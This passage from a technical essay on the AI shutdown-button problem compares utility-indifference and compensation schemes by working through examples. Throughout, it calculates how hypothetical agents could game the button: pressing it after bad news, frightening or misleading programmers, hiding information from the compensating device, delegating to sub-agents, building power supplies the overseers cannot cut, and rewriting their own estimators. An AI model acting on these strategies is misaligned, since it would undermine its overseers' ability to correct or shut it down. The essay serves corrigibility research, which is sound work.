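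The coin example has such a chain, because the arm affects the press and the press determines which branch of U applies. The test keeps the compensation at the level that goes with the arm but lets the button behave as if the agent had only watched, so a random fifth of tosses end in a press. The agent gets 10 after heads, with or without a press. After tails it gets 10 in a fifth of cases and 0 in the rest, an average of 2. Its expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6, compared with 10 when the arm controls the button. The agent therefore has an instrumental control incentive on the press (author's own calculation).

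The agent has no such incentive if it can choose only between devices that press at random, since it scores 5 with any of them. The claim in *Human Control* is therefore correct about how often the button gets pressed but wrong about which cases end in a press.

A diagram in the same paper helps explain the discrepancy. Carey and Everitt draw the indifferent agent as one that imagines its first action has no influence on the instruction, and they calculate its reward in a copy of the model with the instruction fixed at "no shutdown". This cuts the causal path from the action to the instruction, so by the criterion of Everitt and colleagues no incentive can remain. But fixing the instruction is an intervention, and under do(no press) the arm scores 5. Carey and Everitt's algorithm instead conditions on the absence of a request, which gives 10.

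The two calculations agree as long as nothing that influences the button also influences UN. This is true if the agent only watches the toss and the programmers press at random. Building the arm makes the coin a cause of the press, so the calculations differ. They can also differ before the agent builds anything if the programmers press the button when they dislike the agent's results, because the press then depends on whatever produced those results.

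## Fixed weights for the two cases and the asteroid example

The compensation was one way of making the agent ignore how likely a press is. Another is to drop it and simply give the pressed and unpressed cases fixed weights. Arbital calls this "naive utility mixing". Until someone presses the button, the agent scores each action a by

0.75 × E[UN | no press; a] + 0.25 × E[US | press; a]

whatever the real chance of a press. The agent behaves as if that chance were always 25%, so it should see no point in trying to change it.

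In the earlier example with three actions, the rule works as intended. Honest work scores 7.5 plus a quarter of the shutdown reward, and each manipulation scores 6.75 plus the same quarter, so honest work scores highest whatever the size of the reward. The rule also improves on compensation in one respect, because expected US no longer cancels out of the agent's choices. If making its construction machines obey the button raises expected US after a press by 8, the agent will give up to 2.67 units of expected UN to do so (author's own calculations).

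Arbital calls the rule an ad hoc hack because it exempts one probability from the usual calculation of expected utility. It warns that this exemption could interfere with how the agent learns from evidence or make the agent's plans inconsistent over time. Its worked example, however, is a case of managing the news.

### An asteroid with a 99% chance of striking

An asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting the Earth, which is very bad under UN. The agent takes control of the button and commits to pressing it if and only if the asteroid strikes.

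Of 100 equally likely futures, the asteroid strikes in 99 and misses in one. Once the agent commits to pressing the button if the asteroid strikes, the miss is the only future without a press, so it gets the full weight of 0.75. The 99 strikes share the remaining 0.25. The agent therefore acts as if its commitment had cut the chance of a strike to 25%. Arbital adds that the agent would treat a lottery ticket the same way. If it commits to pressing the button when the ticket loses, it acts as if the ticket had a 75% chance of winning.

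This can stop the agent from doing anything useful about the asteroid. Suppose a strike is worth −100 under UN and a miss 0, and US is the same in both cases (author's own figures). If the agent does nothing, the UN part of its score is 0.75 × (−99) = −74.25. If it launches a probe that lowers the chance of a strike to 50%, the UN part is −37.5. The commitment raises it to 0, so the agent makes the commitment instead of launching the probe, and the asteroid still has a 99% chance of striking.

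Arbital distinguishes this failure from that of the uncompensated agent, which would also want the button pressed here. That agent would try to make US apply because a strike counts for less under US than under UN. The fixed-weight agent believes, in effect, that US will apply a quarter of the time whatever it does, so it uses the button to move the strike into that quarter.

The compensated agent of *Corrigibility* behaves like a fixed-weight agent with a weight of 1 on "no press", because it ranks its first actions by E[UN | no press; a1] alone. It would act as if the commitment made an asteroid strike impossible (author's own comparison). Lowering the weight to 0.75 only limits how far the agent can appear to improve its luck.

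### The coin example with fixed weights

The averages without a press are still 5 for watching the coin and 10 for building the arm, so the arm raises the UN part of the agent's score from 0.75 × 5 = 3.75 to 0.75 × 10 = 7.5. A shutdown that always scores 1 under US adds 0.25 to both totals, so the agent builds the arm. It would still build it if the arm used up resources worth 4 under UN, since 0.75 × 6 = 4.5 is more than 3.75 (author's own calculations).

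Because US now counts, the rule discourages some of the more destructive commitments. One example is the earlier commitment to wreck a building after tails, when humans are sure to respond by pressing the button. If US also subtracts 50 for the wreck, and humans hardly ever press the button otherwise, the fixed-weight agent scores about 7.5 + 0.25 × (1 − 50) = −4.75 for this commitment and 4 for watching, so it refuses the commitment. This protection depends on US penalising the damage. If US rewarded only switching off, the agent would make the commitment (author's own calculation).

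The agent can gain even when 0.25 is the real chance of a press, because it can choose which tosses end in one. The unreliable arm from earlier presses the button on only half of the tails, so the chance of a press is exactly 25% if nobody else presses it. The average without a press is then 6.67, and the UN part is 0.75 × 6.67 = 5, compared with 3.75 for an agent that watches while the programmers press at random a quarter of the time (author's own calculation).

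A stricter condition would rule this out. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, call an event unriggable if, after any history of actions and observations, its probability doesn't depend on the policy the agent follows from then on. If button presses were unriggable, the agent could not raise the probability of a press after tails. The fixed-weight rule scores actions as if the agent couldn't influence the button, even though it can.

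### Pressing only when resources are highest

In 2016 the researcher Jessica Taylor gave an example with equal weights, in a comment on the forum post *Double indifference is better indifference*. An agent makes paperclips unless the button has switched its goal to staples. It first receives from 1 to 10 resources, with each whole number equally likely. It may then press the button. After that, it can make one object per resource, and each object is worth 1 under whichever goal applies.

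If button presses are independent of resources, the agent expects to make 5.5 paperclips in the cases without a press and 5.5 staples in the cases with one. Its score is 0.5 × 5.5 + 0.5 × 5.5 = 5.5. If the agent instead presses the button only when it receives 10 resources, it makes 10 staples in the cases with a press. In the cases without one, it has between 1 and 9 resources and makes 5 paperclips on average. Its score rises to 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5, although it still makes 5.5 objects on average (author's own calculation).

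Taylor says that this policy "gerrymanders" probability, because the agent acts as if it received 10 resources half the time instead of a tenth of the time. In the coin example the agent pressed after bad luck, but here it presses after the best luck, because US is different. Shutting down was worth the same after heads and tails, so the agent pressed after tails to leave only heads in the no-press case. Here US counts staples, which depend on resources just as paperclips do, so the agent gains by making its best outcome the only one in either the press case or the no-press case. If it presses on everything except 10, it again scores 7.5, but it presses nine times in ten instead of once (author's own calculation).

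Taylor calls pressing only at 10 the optimal policy, which is true if the agent can't randomise. If it can, it does better by pressing only one time in a hundred when it has 10 resources. The cases with a press still average 10, while those without one now average almost 5.5, so the score rises to just under 7.75. Rarer presses bring the score closer to 7.75, but it never gets there, because with no presses there would be no cases with a press to average (author's own calculation). *All the indifference designs*, a later survey of such proposals, describes the general pattern: an agent with fixed weights will make an event less likely if that makes the reward given the event much larger, because it doesn't account for the lost probability. The survey compares this to how evidential decision theory can favour managing the news.

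### Making the weight match the real probability

The designers also need a way to set the weights. *A brief note on factoring out certain variables* suggests calculating them from a distribution over actions that is separate from the agent's own choice. A commenter objected that those actions might be nothing like what the agent really does. If the designers assume random actions that never alarm anyone, the weight on a press will be close to zero. The agent will then put no effort into checking its button, even when its actual behaviour has made a press likely. Another comment, three years later, pointed out that an agent of this kind could also exploit a lottery.

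Chris Olah and Taylor had proposed a rule that ties the weight to the agent's real behaviour, which Taylor set out in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*. Their version uses do(...) to set the button, but Arbital first considers a simpler version that keeps the conditional expectations. Write q for the weight on a press. The agent looks for an action a0 that has the highest value of

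(1 − q) × E[UN | no press; a] + q × E[US | press; a]

when q equals p(press; a0), the real probability of a press if it takes a0. Such an action is called stable. The agent judges a0 by the right probability, but it judges the alternatives by a0's probability too, so it still sees no benefit in merely changing how likely a press is.

Arbital argues that the asteroid case appears to have no stable action. The table illustrates the argument with the author's own assumed figures: a strike is worth −100 and a miss 0 under both UN and US, and if the agent leaves the button alone, somebody presses it at random one time in ten.

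| Action | Real chance of a press | Score if q = 0.1 | Score if q = 0.99 | Score if q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 0.1 | −99 | −99 | −99 |
| Press only if the asteroid strikes | 0.99 | −10 | −99 | −1 |
| Press only if the asteroid misses | 0.01 | −90 | −1 | −99 |

The agent starts with q = 0.1. Pressing only after a strike looks best, because it seems to cut the chance of a strike to 10%. But a strike is 99% likely, so this commitment makes a press 99% likely. With q = 0.99, the commitment gains nothing, and the agent would rather press only after a miss. Every strike then falls among the cases without a press, which have a weight of 0.01. That commitment makes the real chance of a press 1%. With q = 0.01, the agent again prefers to press only after a strike, so it keeps switching between the two commitments.

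The example is only an illustration. Arbital says only that the rule "looks like it should fail", and the cycle depends on an unstated assumption that a strike is also bad under US. If US rewards shutting down and ignores asteroids, pressing only after a strike is stable, because at q = 0.99 it scores 0, compared with −1 for pressing only after a miss and −0.99 for leaving the button alone. The same holds as long as a strike lowers US by no more than about 1 (author's own calculation). Elsewhere, Arbital describes a possible US under which a strike is "not so bad", which may well be closer to this case than to the one in the table.

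The argument also leaves out mixtures of actions. If the agent tosses a fair coin to choose between the two commitments, the real chance of a press is 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5. At q = 0.5, both commitments score −50 and leaving the button alone scores −99, so the mixture is stable because the agent can't improve on it. Taylor uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to show that a stable mixture always exists for the version with do(...). The same reasoning should cover the conditional version if the agent has finitely many actions, each of which leaves both a press and no press possible (author's own inference).

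Taylor's resource example does produce the cycle if the agent can't randomise. For any q below 0.5, the best policy is to press on everything except 10, which makes the real chance of a press 0.9. For any q above 0.5, the best policy is to press only on 10, which makes the real chance 0.1. At exactly 0.5 the two policies tie for best, but neither makes the real chance 0.5, so no policy is stable (author's own derivation).

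But finding a stable action doesn't solve the problem. The mixture in the asteroid case consists of two ways of managing the news, and the asteroid is as likely to strike as before. In one version of the coin example, the programmers press at random in a fifth of cases and shutdown earns 1. The real chance of a press is then 0.2 if the agent watches and 0.6 if it builds the arm. At q = 0.2, watching scores 4.2 and building the arm scores 8.2, so watching isn't stable. At q = 0.6, building the arm scores 4.6 and watching scores 2.6, so building the arm is stable (author's own calculation).

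## Compensation worked out for each observation

The compensation in *Corrigibility* and the fixed weights both use the average UN over the cases without a press, and the agent can raise that average by choosing which cases those are. In 2014 a forum commenter called Karl proposed a compensation that doesn't use this average. After a press, the agent receives the best UN it could still have attained given what it actually observed, so if the coin landed tails, it receives the best UN it could have attained given tails.

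### Karl's formula

Karl was responding to a post by Soares, whose forum name is So8res. So8res (2014), in *Introducing Corrigibility (an FAI research subfield)*, announced the technical report in which he and his co-authors set out the shutdown problem. The agent in that report chooses its first action as if nobody would ever press the button. Karl suggested an agent that chooses as if it would go on pursuing UN even after a press:

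U(a1, o, a2) = UN(a1, o, a2), if o is not in Press

U(a1, o, a2) = US(a1, o, a2) + f(a1, o) − g(a1, o), if o is in Press

Here f(a1, o) is the highest UN the agent could get from any second action, given a1 and o, and g(a1, o) is the highest US it could get. Karl's explanation makes it clear that he swapped the two conditions by mistake. As typed, they would make the agent shut down only while the button stayed unpressed.

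Neither f(a1, o) nor g(a1, o) depends on the second action the agent really takes, so after a press it still picks whatever maximises US. That earns it g(a1, o), which the formula then subtracts, leaving f(a1, o). Without a press, the agent picks whatever maximises UN, and that also earns it f(a1, o). So

E[U; a1] = E[f(a1, o); a1]

where the average runs over every observation. Press has dropped out of the calculation entirely. It determines what the agent does in its second action but has no effect on how it scores the first.

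In the coin example, UN depends only on the coin, so f is 10 after heads and 0 after tails. The table compares the agent's totals when shutdown earns 1 and the programmers press the button at random in a fifth of cases (author's own calculation).

| Result | Original compensation, agent watches | Original compensation, agent builds the arm | Karl's compensation, either action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, no press | 10 | 10 | 10 |
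| Heads, press | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Tails, no press | 0 | does not occur | 0 |
| Tails, press | 5 | 10 | 0 |

The arm used to make every tails worth 10 to the agent. Now tails with a press is worth 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, the same as tails without one. Heads is worth 10 and comes up half the time, so building the arm and just watching both score 5. If the arm uses up resources worth 4 under UN, building it scores only 1, so the agent doesn't build it.

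The other cases also give the intended results (author's own calculations). The gamble with a one-in-a-million chance of 60 scores about −9,999.99, so the agent takes the certain 50. Committing to wreck a building after tails scores −20. The agent whose best discovery would horrify its programmers scores 19 whether or not they would press the button, so it gains nothing by changing the programmers.

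Another commenter, interstice, asked how this differed from indifference. Karl replied that his agent would not manage the news and still had no reason to prevent a press. It does care about the news, though. If somebody else has installed an arm that presses on tails, Karl's agent learns from a press that it will get 0 instead of 10. The commenter lackofcheese said "indifference" was therefore no longer the right word. The agent is instead indifferent to whether a given observation counts as a press.

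### Which part of the formula does the work

Karl said the important part of his change was that the formula values UN by the second action that would be best for UN, instead of the one the agent takes. He said the use of the actual observation was not the important part.

Suppose an agent can get a UN of 10 by carrying on and 0 by shutting down. Karl's formula gives it 10 after a press. If the formula used the UN that the agent gets while shutting down, the compensation would be 0, and the agent would give up almost 10 units to stop anyone from pressing the button (author's own example). The coin example can't show why this matters, because shutting down there doesn't reduce UN.

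He was also right that the designers don't strictly need the exact observation in the three-step model. They could award the average of f over all the cases with a press. With the arm in place, 60 of 100 tosses end in a press and 10 of those are heads, so the average is 100/60. The 60 awards add up to 100 points, the same total Karl's formula gives for those tosses (author's own calculation). The designers only have to avoid using an average from unpressed cases to compensate for pressed ones.

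### A fixed share for shutting down well

Karl's formula cancels US out of the agent's first choice, as the original compensation did, so it leaves the problem with subagents unsolved. In the same thread, lackofcheese tried to repair this as well, and the first attempt brought back managing the news:

U(a1, o, a2) = UN(a1, o, a2) + E[g(a1, o) | press; a1], if o is not in Press

U(a1, o, a2) = US(a1, o, a2) + f(a1, o) − E[f(a1, o) | press; a1] + E[f(a1, o) | no press; a1], if o is in Press

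The idea was to stop subtracting expected US after a press and to add the same amount when there is no press. The agent would then benefit from a good shutdown without benefiting from a press. The formula contains Karl's f(a1, o), but it also subtracts the average of f over the pressed cases, so the two cancel in expectation. What remains is the average over the unpressed cases, and the agent ranks its first actions by

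E[f(a1, o) | no press; a1] + E[g(a1, o) | press; a1]

If shutdown earns 1, building the arm scores 10 + 1 = 11 and watching scores 5 + 1 = 6, so the agent builds the arm (author's own calculation). Karl pointed out that the agent would then manage the news "from both sides". It would want the shutdown button pressed after news that is bad under UN, and not pressed after news that is bad under US.

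This is the fixed-weight rule again, with equal weights and every score doubled, so Taylor's example with paperclips and staples, from two years later, illustrates the flaw Karl had spotted. In reply to Karl, lackofcheese admitted missing that managing the news meant moving observations between the two sets.

The next version dropped the averages, and its general form gives US a fixed share, here written q:

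U(a1, o, a2) = (1 − q) × UN(a1, o, a2) + q × g(a1, o), if o is not in Press

U(a1, o, a2) = q × US(a1, o, a2) + (1 − q) × f(a1, o), if o is in Press

In each line only one term depends on the second action. The agent pursues UN without a press and US after one. When it chooses its first action, both lines are worth (1 − q) × f(a1, o) + q × g(a1, o), so it maximises

(1 − q) × E[f(a1, o); a1] + q × E[g(a1, o); a1]

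The agent acts as if it would have to shut down with probability q whatever it observed. As q approaches 0, its first choices approach those of Karl's agent. But q can't be exactly 0, because the agent would then have no reason to prefer any second action over another after a press.

The weights here are fixed, like Arbital's, but they apply to averages over all the cases instead of two separate groups, so the agent gains nothing by sorting cases into one group or the other. With q = 0.25, the UN part of the agent's score in the asteroid example is −74.25 whether or not it commits to pressing the button after a strike. The agent launches the probe because that raises this part of its score to −37.5. In the paperclip example, with equal weights, every policy for pressing the button scores 5.5 (author's own calculations).

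The agent will now also give something up to make a shutdown safe, as it would under Arbital's fixed weights. But lackofcheese worried that when the stakes are large, an agent might decide it has to take over the world to save it, start building an army of subagents, and conclude that making them open to correction isn't worth the risk of failure. With q = 0.25 and 1,000 units of UN at stake, US would have to fall by more than 3,000 to change the agent's decision (author's own calculation). Raising the share of US in every decision would make it dominate the small ones. lackofcheese suggested writing a US that penalises large failures more heavily than small ones, but this relies more on a function that nobody yet knows how to write.

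So8res welcomed the proposal and said that he and his colleagues had found something similar. He noted that q adds no real freedom, since doubling US has the same effect as doubling its weight relative to UN. He also rewrote the formula with do(...), which creates its own problem. He wasn't confident in the result, because the group had taken a while to notice the problem of managing the news in their first version.

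*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020; first released in 2019) presents a related formal method. In its example, an agent runs a car factory and has a reason to lobby against a button that makes petrol cars unprofitable. The designers could remove that reason by choosing exactly the right reward for electric cars after a press, but they would have to know the figure in advance. Holtman instead has the agent calculate the correction when the button is pressed, an idea he credits to Armstrong. He says his agents meet all the requirements in *Corrigibility*, including the one about subagents.

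### Bob's walk to Tower Bridge

The repair came up again in 2025, after Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that nobody yet knows how to build superhuman AI safely. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which did much of the early research on shutdown. The forum post *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* reprinted the book's online supplement, *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, for discussion.

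The supplement explains the problem through a conversation with a computer scientist who keeps suggesting fixes. One is to scale the two utility functions so that the agent expects the same utility from both, but this fails after a setback, just as a fixed reward does. The computer scientist then proposes "some other clever idea", without specifying it. The reply is that this amounts to making the agent believe that nobody can ever press the button. Such an agent would terrify its user into pressing the button whenever it had a setback. Because it believes that presses can't happen, it would then consider setbacks impossible too.

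That is a fair account of the compensation in *Corrigibility*, except that the agent has to commit before it knows about the setback. According to the supplement, MIRI ran workshops on the problem with mathematicians, including an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, but nobody came up with a really good idea.

One commenter on the forum post disagreed. The commenter had thought of a solution within minutes, then found that it matched Armstrong's utility indifference plus "a known tweak" that avoids managing the news. The commenter thought this fully solved the narrow problem of switching an agent between two utility functions without giving it a reason to control the switch, and wondered why the book treated that problem as open.

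The comment illustrates the tweak with a walk through London. Bob is heading for Tower Bridge, and when he arrives he will earn £1 for every minute left until midnight. Alice is also out walking and carries a button. If anyone presses it, Bob must go to St Paul's Cathedral instead and no longer earns anything for reaching the bridge. When the button is pressed, a device calculates how long each journey would take from Bob's location and adjusts his reward by the difference. If he is 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 from the cathedral, he gets an extra £10.

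Suppose Alice presses the button at 10 p.m. and a blocked road can make the bridge, but not the cathedral, harder to reach (author's own figures).

| Roads at 10 p.m. | Minutes to the bridge | Reward without a press | Reward at the cathedral | Adjustment | Total after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 20 | £100 | £90 | +£10 | £100 |
| Blocked on the way to the bridge | 50 | £70 | £90 | −£20 | £70 |

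The blocked road costs Bob £30 whether or not he presses the button. If the device had fixed the £10 payment before he met the blockage, pressing would now bring him £100 instead of £70, so he would want to press. This is the objection to scaling the two functions in advance. Because the device recalculates when he presses, the payment becomes a deduction and he has no incentive to press.

Planning ahead doesn't help Bob either. Suppose he expects the road to be blocked on half of his walks. Without a plan, he expects £85. If the device used the average over walks without a press, as in *Corrigibility*, he could plan to frighten Alice into pressing whenever he met a blockage. Every walk without a press would then earn £100, so the plan would score £100. With the adjustment in the London example, the plan still scores £85, and every minute he spends frightening Alice costs him £1 (author's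 own calculation).

The commenter was flexible about how the compensation is calculated. The device could calculate it, Bob's utility function could include the calculation from the start, or an actuary who knew everything that had happened could work it out afterwards. These methods give the same answer only if the calculation accounts for everything Bob knows.

### What the two sides disagree about

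The comment had no visible direct reply in *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* as of August 2026. Another reader in the thread asked what Yudkowsky or Soares thought of a proposal by the researcher John Wentworth, which is also meant to avoid the frightened-user problem, by using do(...) instead of conditional probabilities. A different commenter argued that MIRI's failure to solve the problem was only weak evidence that it was hard, because *Corrigibility* had considered only agents that maximise expected utility.

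In a separate forum comment, Holtman writes that MIRI has no mathematical proof that corrigibility is impossible, because the paper showed only that one approach failed. He thinks it failed because it used a conditional probability where it needed one of Pearl's counterfactuals. Karl's formula may avoid the problem without a counterfactual about the button. It holds the press fixed and depends only on what the agent could have achieved by acting differently afterwards.

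The commenter is right that an agent can switch between two utility functions without gaining anything by frightening its user after a setback, as Karl had shown in the thread under Soares's announcement. But the supplement also requires the agent to keep the switching code intact when it can rewrite itself, and to install the same button on any robots it builds.

Bob falls short of this, by the commenter's own account. He could take a slightly longer route that passes close to both landmarks, in case Alice presses the button, but he "won't spare even one second". Suppose this route would leave him 21 minutes from the bridge and 10 from the cathedral at 10 p.m. If Alice then pressed the button, he would earn £110 at the cathedral and lose £11 through the adjustment, for a total of £99. The direct route pays £100 with or without a press. Because the adjustment cancels everything he gains by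 being prepared, he takes the direct route even if Alice is almost certain to redirect him (author's own calculation).

With the fixed share that lackofcheese proposed, he would choose the longer route instead. If the cathedral counts for a tenth of his score, the direct route is worth 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 90 = 99 and the longer one 0.9 × 99 + 0.1 × 110 = 100.1 (author's own calculation). So a remedy for this part of the problem was also available in 2014, though it would still be hard to write US and decide how much it should count.

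Neither version gives the agent a reason to keep the button working. In the 2014 thread, a commenter called V_V imagined programmers who press the button with a remote-controlled robotic arm, and an agent that dismantles the arm because it wants the metal for paperclips, not because it wants to avoid shutdown. V_V was objecting to the original compensation, but the objection applies equally to the repairs, since they also leave the chance of a press out of the agent's score. So8res agreed that this was a real problem and said the paper already discussed it.

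### When a press changes more than the agent's goal

Karl's formula also needs a value of UN for the case where somebody presses the button and the agent carries on, which is never supposed to happen. This difficulty doesn't arise in the coin example, because UN depends only on the coin, or in the London example, because pressing Alice's button doesn't change the length of the streets.

A real press would probably have other effects. For instance, the programmers might cut the power, which would make it hard for the agent to achieve much by carrying on. In the earlier example, honest work is worth 10 and leads to a press 30% of the time, while misleading the programmers reduces UN by one unit and lowers the chance of a press to 10%. Suppose that after a press, the best the agent could do by carrying on is worth 4 if it had been honest and 3 if it had misled them. Karl's formula then gives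 honest work 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2 and misleading them 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 3 = 8.4, so the agent misleads the programmers, although the original compensation would have kept it honest (author's own calculation).

The agent might do something worse and give up one unit of UN to build a power supply that the programmers can't cut, so that carrying on after a press would be worth 9. This option scores 9 overall, more than either of the others (author's own calculation). The agent would still shut down when told to, because after a press it maximises US. But it would have equipped itself to ignore the order, because it values its first action as if it were going to carry on after a press.

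The fixed share can create the opposite incentive. Suppose the agent's machines stop safely only when they receive the button's signal, so the best attainable US is 8 higher after a press, while the best attainable UN is the same. With q = 0.25, each press then gains the agent two points, which gives it a reason to cause one (author's own calculation).

In both cases, pressing the button changes what the agent could achieve, and the formula counts that change as a gain or a loss. The designers could try to exclude these effects by valuing UN as if nobody had pressed the button, while keeping everything else the agent observed. They would then need to specify what "everything else" includes, which Karl's formula didn't require because it used only the actual button state.

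## When the compensation misses what the agent knows

Bob has no reason to press Alice's button because the device that adjusts his reward uses the same traffic news as he does. If the device had less news than Bob, it would make mistakes that he could predict and exploit. All compensation is an estimate, and an agent may be able to influence the information it is based on. Arbital warns more generally that if a utility function depends naively on observations, the agent has an incentive to manipulate them.

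### Choosing what to look at

An agent's simplest strategy could be to look at only some of the evidence. Suppose that after a press, the agent in the coin example receives the average UN given everything it knows at that moment. The programmers press at random, and the agent decides beforehand whether to look at the coin. If it doesn't look, a press brings it 5. If it looks, a press brings it 10 after heads and 0 after tails, which still averages 5. If it instead looks at a blurred photograph that shows the correct side 80% of the time, a press brings it 8 or 2 equally often, which again averages 5.

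Stopping as soon as the news is good doesn't help either. Suppose the agent takes one such photograph, stops if it shows heads, and otherwise takes a second one with its own 20% chance of error. Half the time, it stops after the first photograph with an estimate of 8. In the other half, the second photograph raises its estimate from 2 to 5 in 32% of cases and lowers it to about 0.6 in the rest, so the average there stays at 2. The agent therefore receives 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 2 = 5 on average (author's own calculations). By the law of total expectation, the agent's possible final estimates, weighted by their probabilities, average out to its starting estimate.

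The agent could also build the arm and avoid looking at the coin. But if it knows how the arm works, it can infer tails from a press. Compensation based on everything the agent knows would be 0 after a press, and the arm would score 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, the same as watching (author's own calculation).

### The sleeping agent and its sub-agent

Armstrong relied on this kind of compensation in his reply to Taylor's example of the agent that switches from paperclips to staples only when it has 10 resources. In the comments on *Double indifference is better indifference*, he wrote that after a press, an agent with n resources gains the value it could expect from them under the old goal and loses the value it could expect under the new one. Its expected total is therefore the same with or without a press. Since this holds for every n, the agent gains nothing by pressing only at certain values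 of n.

Taylor then described an agent that doesn't know n. The main agent builds a sub-agent and sleeps through the rest of the game, so it can't see what happens. The sub-agent receives from 1 to 10 resources, each of which can only be used to make one paperclip. It can press the button that changes the main agent's goal to staples, and it can make 42 staples regardless of its resources.

If the sub-agent never presses the button, the main agent expects 5.5 paperclips. Taylor compared this with a sub-agent that presses whenever it receives 5 resources or fewer. The cases without a press then have 6 to 10 resources and yield 8 paperclips on average. After a press, the main agent earns 42 for the staples, loses the 42 it expected to earn, and receives 8 in compensation. Its score is

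0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × (42 + 8 − 42) = 8

The sub-agent really makes only 4 paperclips on average, because it makes none after a press (author's own calculation).

The agent in the 2010 lottery discussion tried something similar when it stopped observing the world until midnight. In Taylor's case, the main agent sees nothing, but it builds a sub-agent that sees the resources and acts on them. The presses depend on information that the compensation leaves out.

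The score depends on how the designers calculate the compensation. The first row below is Taylor's calculation, and the others are the author's own.

| Compensation for the lost paperclips | Average amount after a press | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the cases without a press | 8 | 8 |
| Average over all cases | 5.5 | 6.75 |
| Average over the cases with a press | 3 | 5.5 |
| Number the sub-agent could actually have made | 3 | 5.5 |

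As the third row shows, the compensation only has to account for what a press reveals about the resources. Armstrong's own reply was to base the compensation on cases in which somebody presses the button but it happens to fail, which also brings the score back to 5.5.

### The gain from a fixed average

The second row of the table is an example of a general rule. Suppose the compensation is fixed at μ, the average UN over all cases, and shutting down is worth the same under US in every case. The agent's total is then UN without a press and μ after one. If the agent, or something it has built, can see how UN will turn out before anyone presses, it can choose the larger of the two amounts each time. It does best by pressing after every below-average outcome, and its score is E[max(UN, μ)]. Compared with leaving the button alone, it gains

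E[max(UN, μ)] − μ

In Taylor's example, the sub-agent presses in the five cases worth 1 to 5 resources, and the main agent receives 5.5 each time. The other five cases bring in 6 to 10. The main agent therefore averages 6.75, a gain of 1.25 over 5.5. For the coin, the gain is 7.5 − 5 = 2.5. Since the amounts above and below an average balance out, the gain equals half the average distance between UN and μ. It is zero only if UN never varies (author's own derivation).

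This is much less than an agent can gain from the compensation in *Corrigibility*. Suppose the good outcome is worth 1,000 and has a probability of one in 1,000. The average over the cases without a press can then rise from 1 to 1,000, while a fixed average gives the agent a score of just under 2. With a fixed average, the agent also turns down the earlier one-in-a-million gamble. A press after a loss gives it the gamble's very low average, so the button improves its score by only about 0.01.

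But the agent still takes too many risks, because compensation fixed at the average raises every bad result to the average and leaves the good results alone. Suppose the agent can choose between a certain 5 and a coin toss that brings 9 or 0. The toss is worth 4.5 on average, so a UN-maximiser would take the 5. If the agent can press after a loss, the toss scores 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 4.5 = 6.75, so the agent tosses the coin (author's own calculations).

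The designers can reduce the gain by using more of the available information, but they don't remove it until they have used everything relevant. In Taylor's example, suppose they calculate the compensation knowing whether the sub-agent received more than 5 resources, but not the exact number. The compensation is then 3 if it received 5 or fewer and 8 if it received more. The sub-agent presses at 1, 2, 6 and 7, and the main agent scores 6.1 instead of 6.75 (author's own calculation).

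### A road closure the device misses

As before, a closure on half of Bob's walks cuts his reward at Tower Bridge from £100 to £70, while St Paul's is always worth £90. Suppose Bob can see the closure but the device has no traffic news. The device always values the bridge at the average of £85, so it deducts £5 after a press and leaves Bob with £85.

If the road is blocked, Bob now earns £15 more from a press than from walking on. If it's clear, he walks on and earns £100. His average rises by £7.50, from £85 to £92.50, as the rule predicts. Because the compensation misses what he knows, he would spend up to 15 minutes frightening Alice into a press after meeting a closure. When the road is clear, he would go up to 15 minutes out of his way to avoid her, because a press would cost him £15.

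The result is worse if the device is wrong on average. If its map shows every road as clear, it adds £10 after a press even when the road is blocked. Bob then earns £100 on every walk and gains £15 on average.

Bob also has a reason to keep traffic news from the device. If it normally receives live news, he can expect £85 whatever he does with the button. If he cuts off the news before setting out, he can expect £92.50, so he would spend up to seven and a half minutes cutting it off. And if the device relied on Bob to report closures, he would keep quiet about them and press the button.

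Using more information than Bob has causes no such trouble. Suppose an actuary works out Bob's reward afterwards, knowing about a closure that Bob hadn't reached when somebody pressed the button. Bob's total after the press may be £100 or £70, but given what he knew at the time, he expected £85 whether or not the button was pressed (author's own calculations). The designers can therefore err on the side of using too much information.

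### Rewriting the estimator

The designers could try to close this gap by calculating the compensation with the agent's own estimator, the probability model it uses to predict results, so that the calculation can draw on everything the agent knows. But an agent that can modify itself may also be able to modify its estimator. Armstrong told Taylor that this was the real weakness of his original proposal. In his view, the agent had an incentive to rig the estimator but not the probabilities. He added that any real estimator would be an approximation, so changes to it were conceivable.

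Armstrong (2016), in *Double Corrigibility*, points out that both expectations in the usual compensation come from whatever estimator the agent uses at the time of the press. If the agent knows a press may come, it can gain by switching to an estimator that overrates the old goal and underrates the new one.

Suppose the agent's honest estimator puts UN at 6 without a press and US at 2 after a press. The compensation is 6 − 2 = 4, so the agent's total after a press is 2 + 4 = 6. If the agent first adopts an estimator that puts UN at 9 and US at 1, the compensation is 9 − 1 = 8. Shutting down is still worth 2, so the total is 2 + 8 = 10.

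The agent gains from the switch only if there is a press. If the chance of a press is p and the new estimator doesn't otherwise change what the agent does, the switch is worth 4p. An agent planning the switch would therefore want a press to be as likely as possible. After the switch, it no longer sees any advantage in a press, because the new estimator values both cases at 9 (author's own calculations). Armstrong also notes that the agent deciding to do the rewiring isn't indifferent, although the rewired agent probably is.

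The agent also has to use the new estimator for its later decisions, so it won't ruin the estimator completely, though Armstrong thinks it can still "twist it a bit".

### How much bad judgement the agent will accept

A follow-up post, *Example of double indifference*, examines that limit with a coin toss. UN is 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and US is the reverse. The agent knows that its goal will change from UN to US before the toss. Its current estimator treats the coin as fair, but the agent can first adopt one that is certain of heads.

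With the fair-coin estimator, the two goals look equally valuable, so the compensation is 0 and the agent expects 0.5 in total. With the other estimator, UN seems to be worth 1 and US 0, so the compensation is 1. Under the fair-coin estimator, the real value of US is still 0.5, so the agent expects 1.5 in total if it makes the change.

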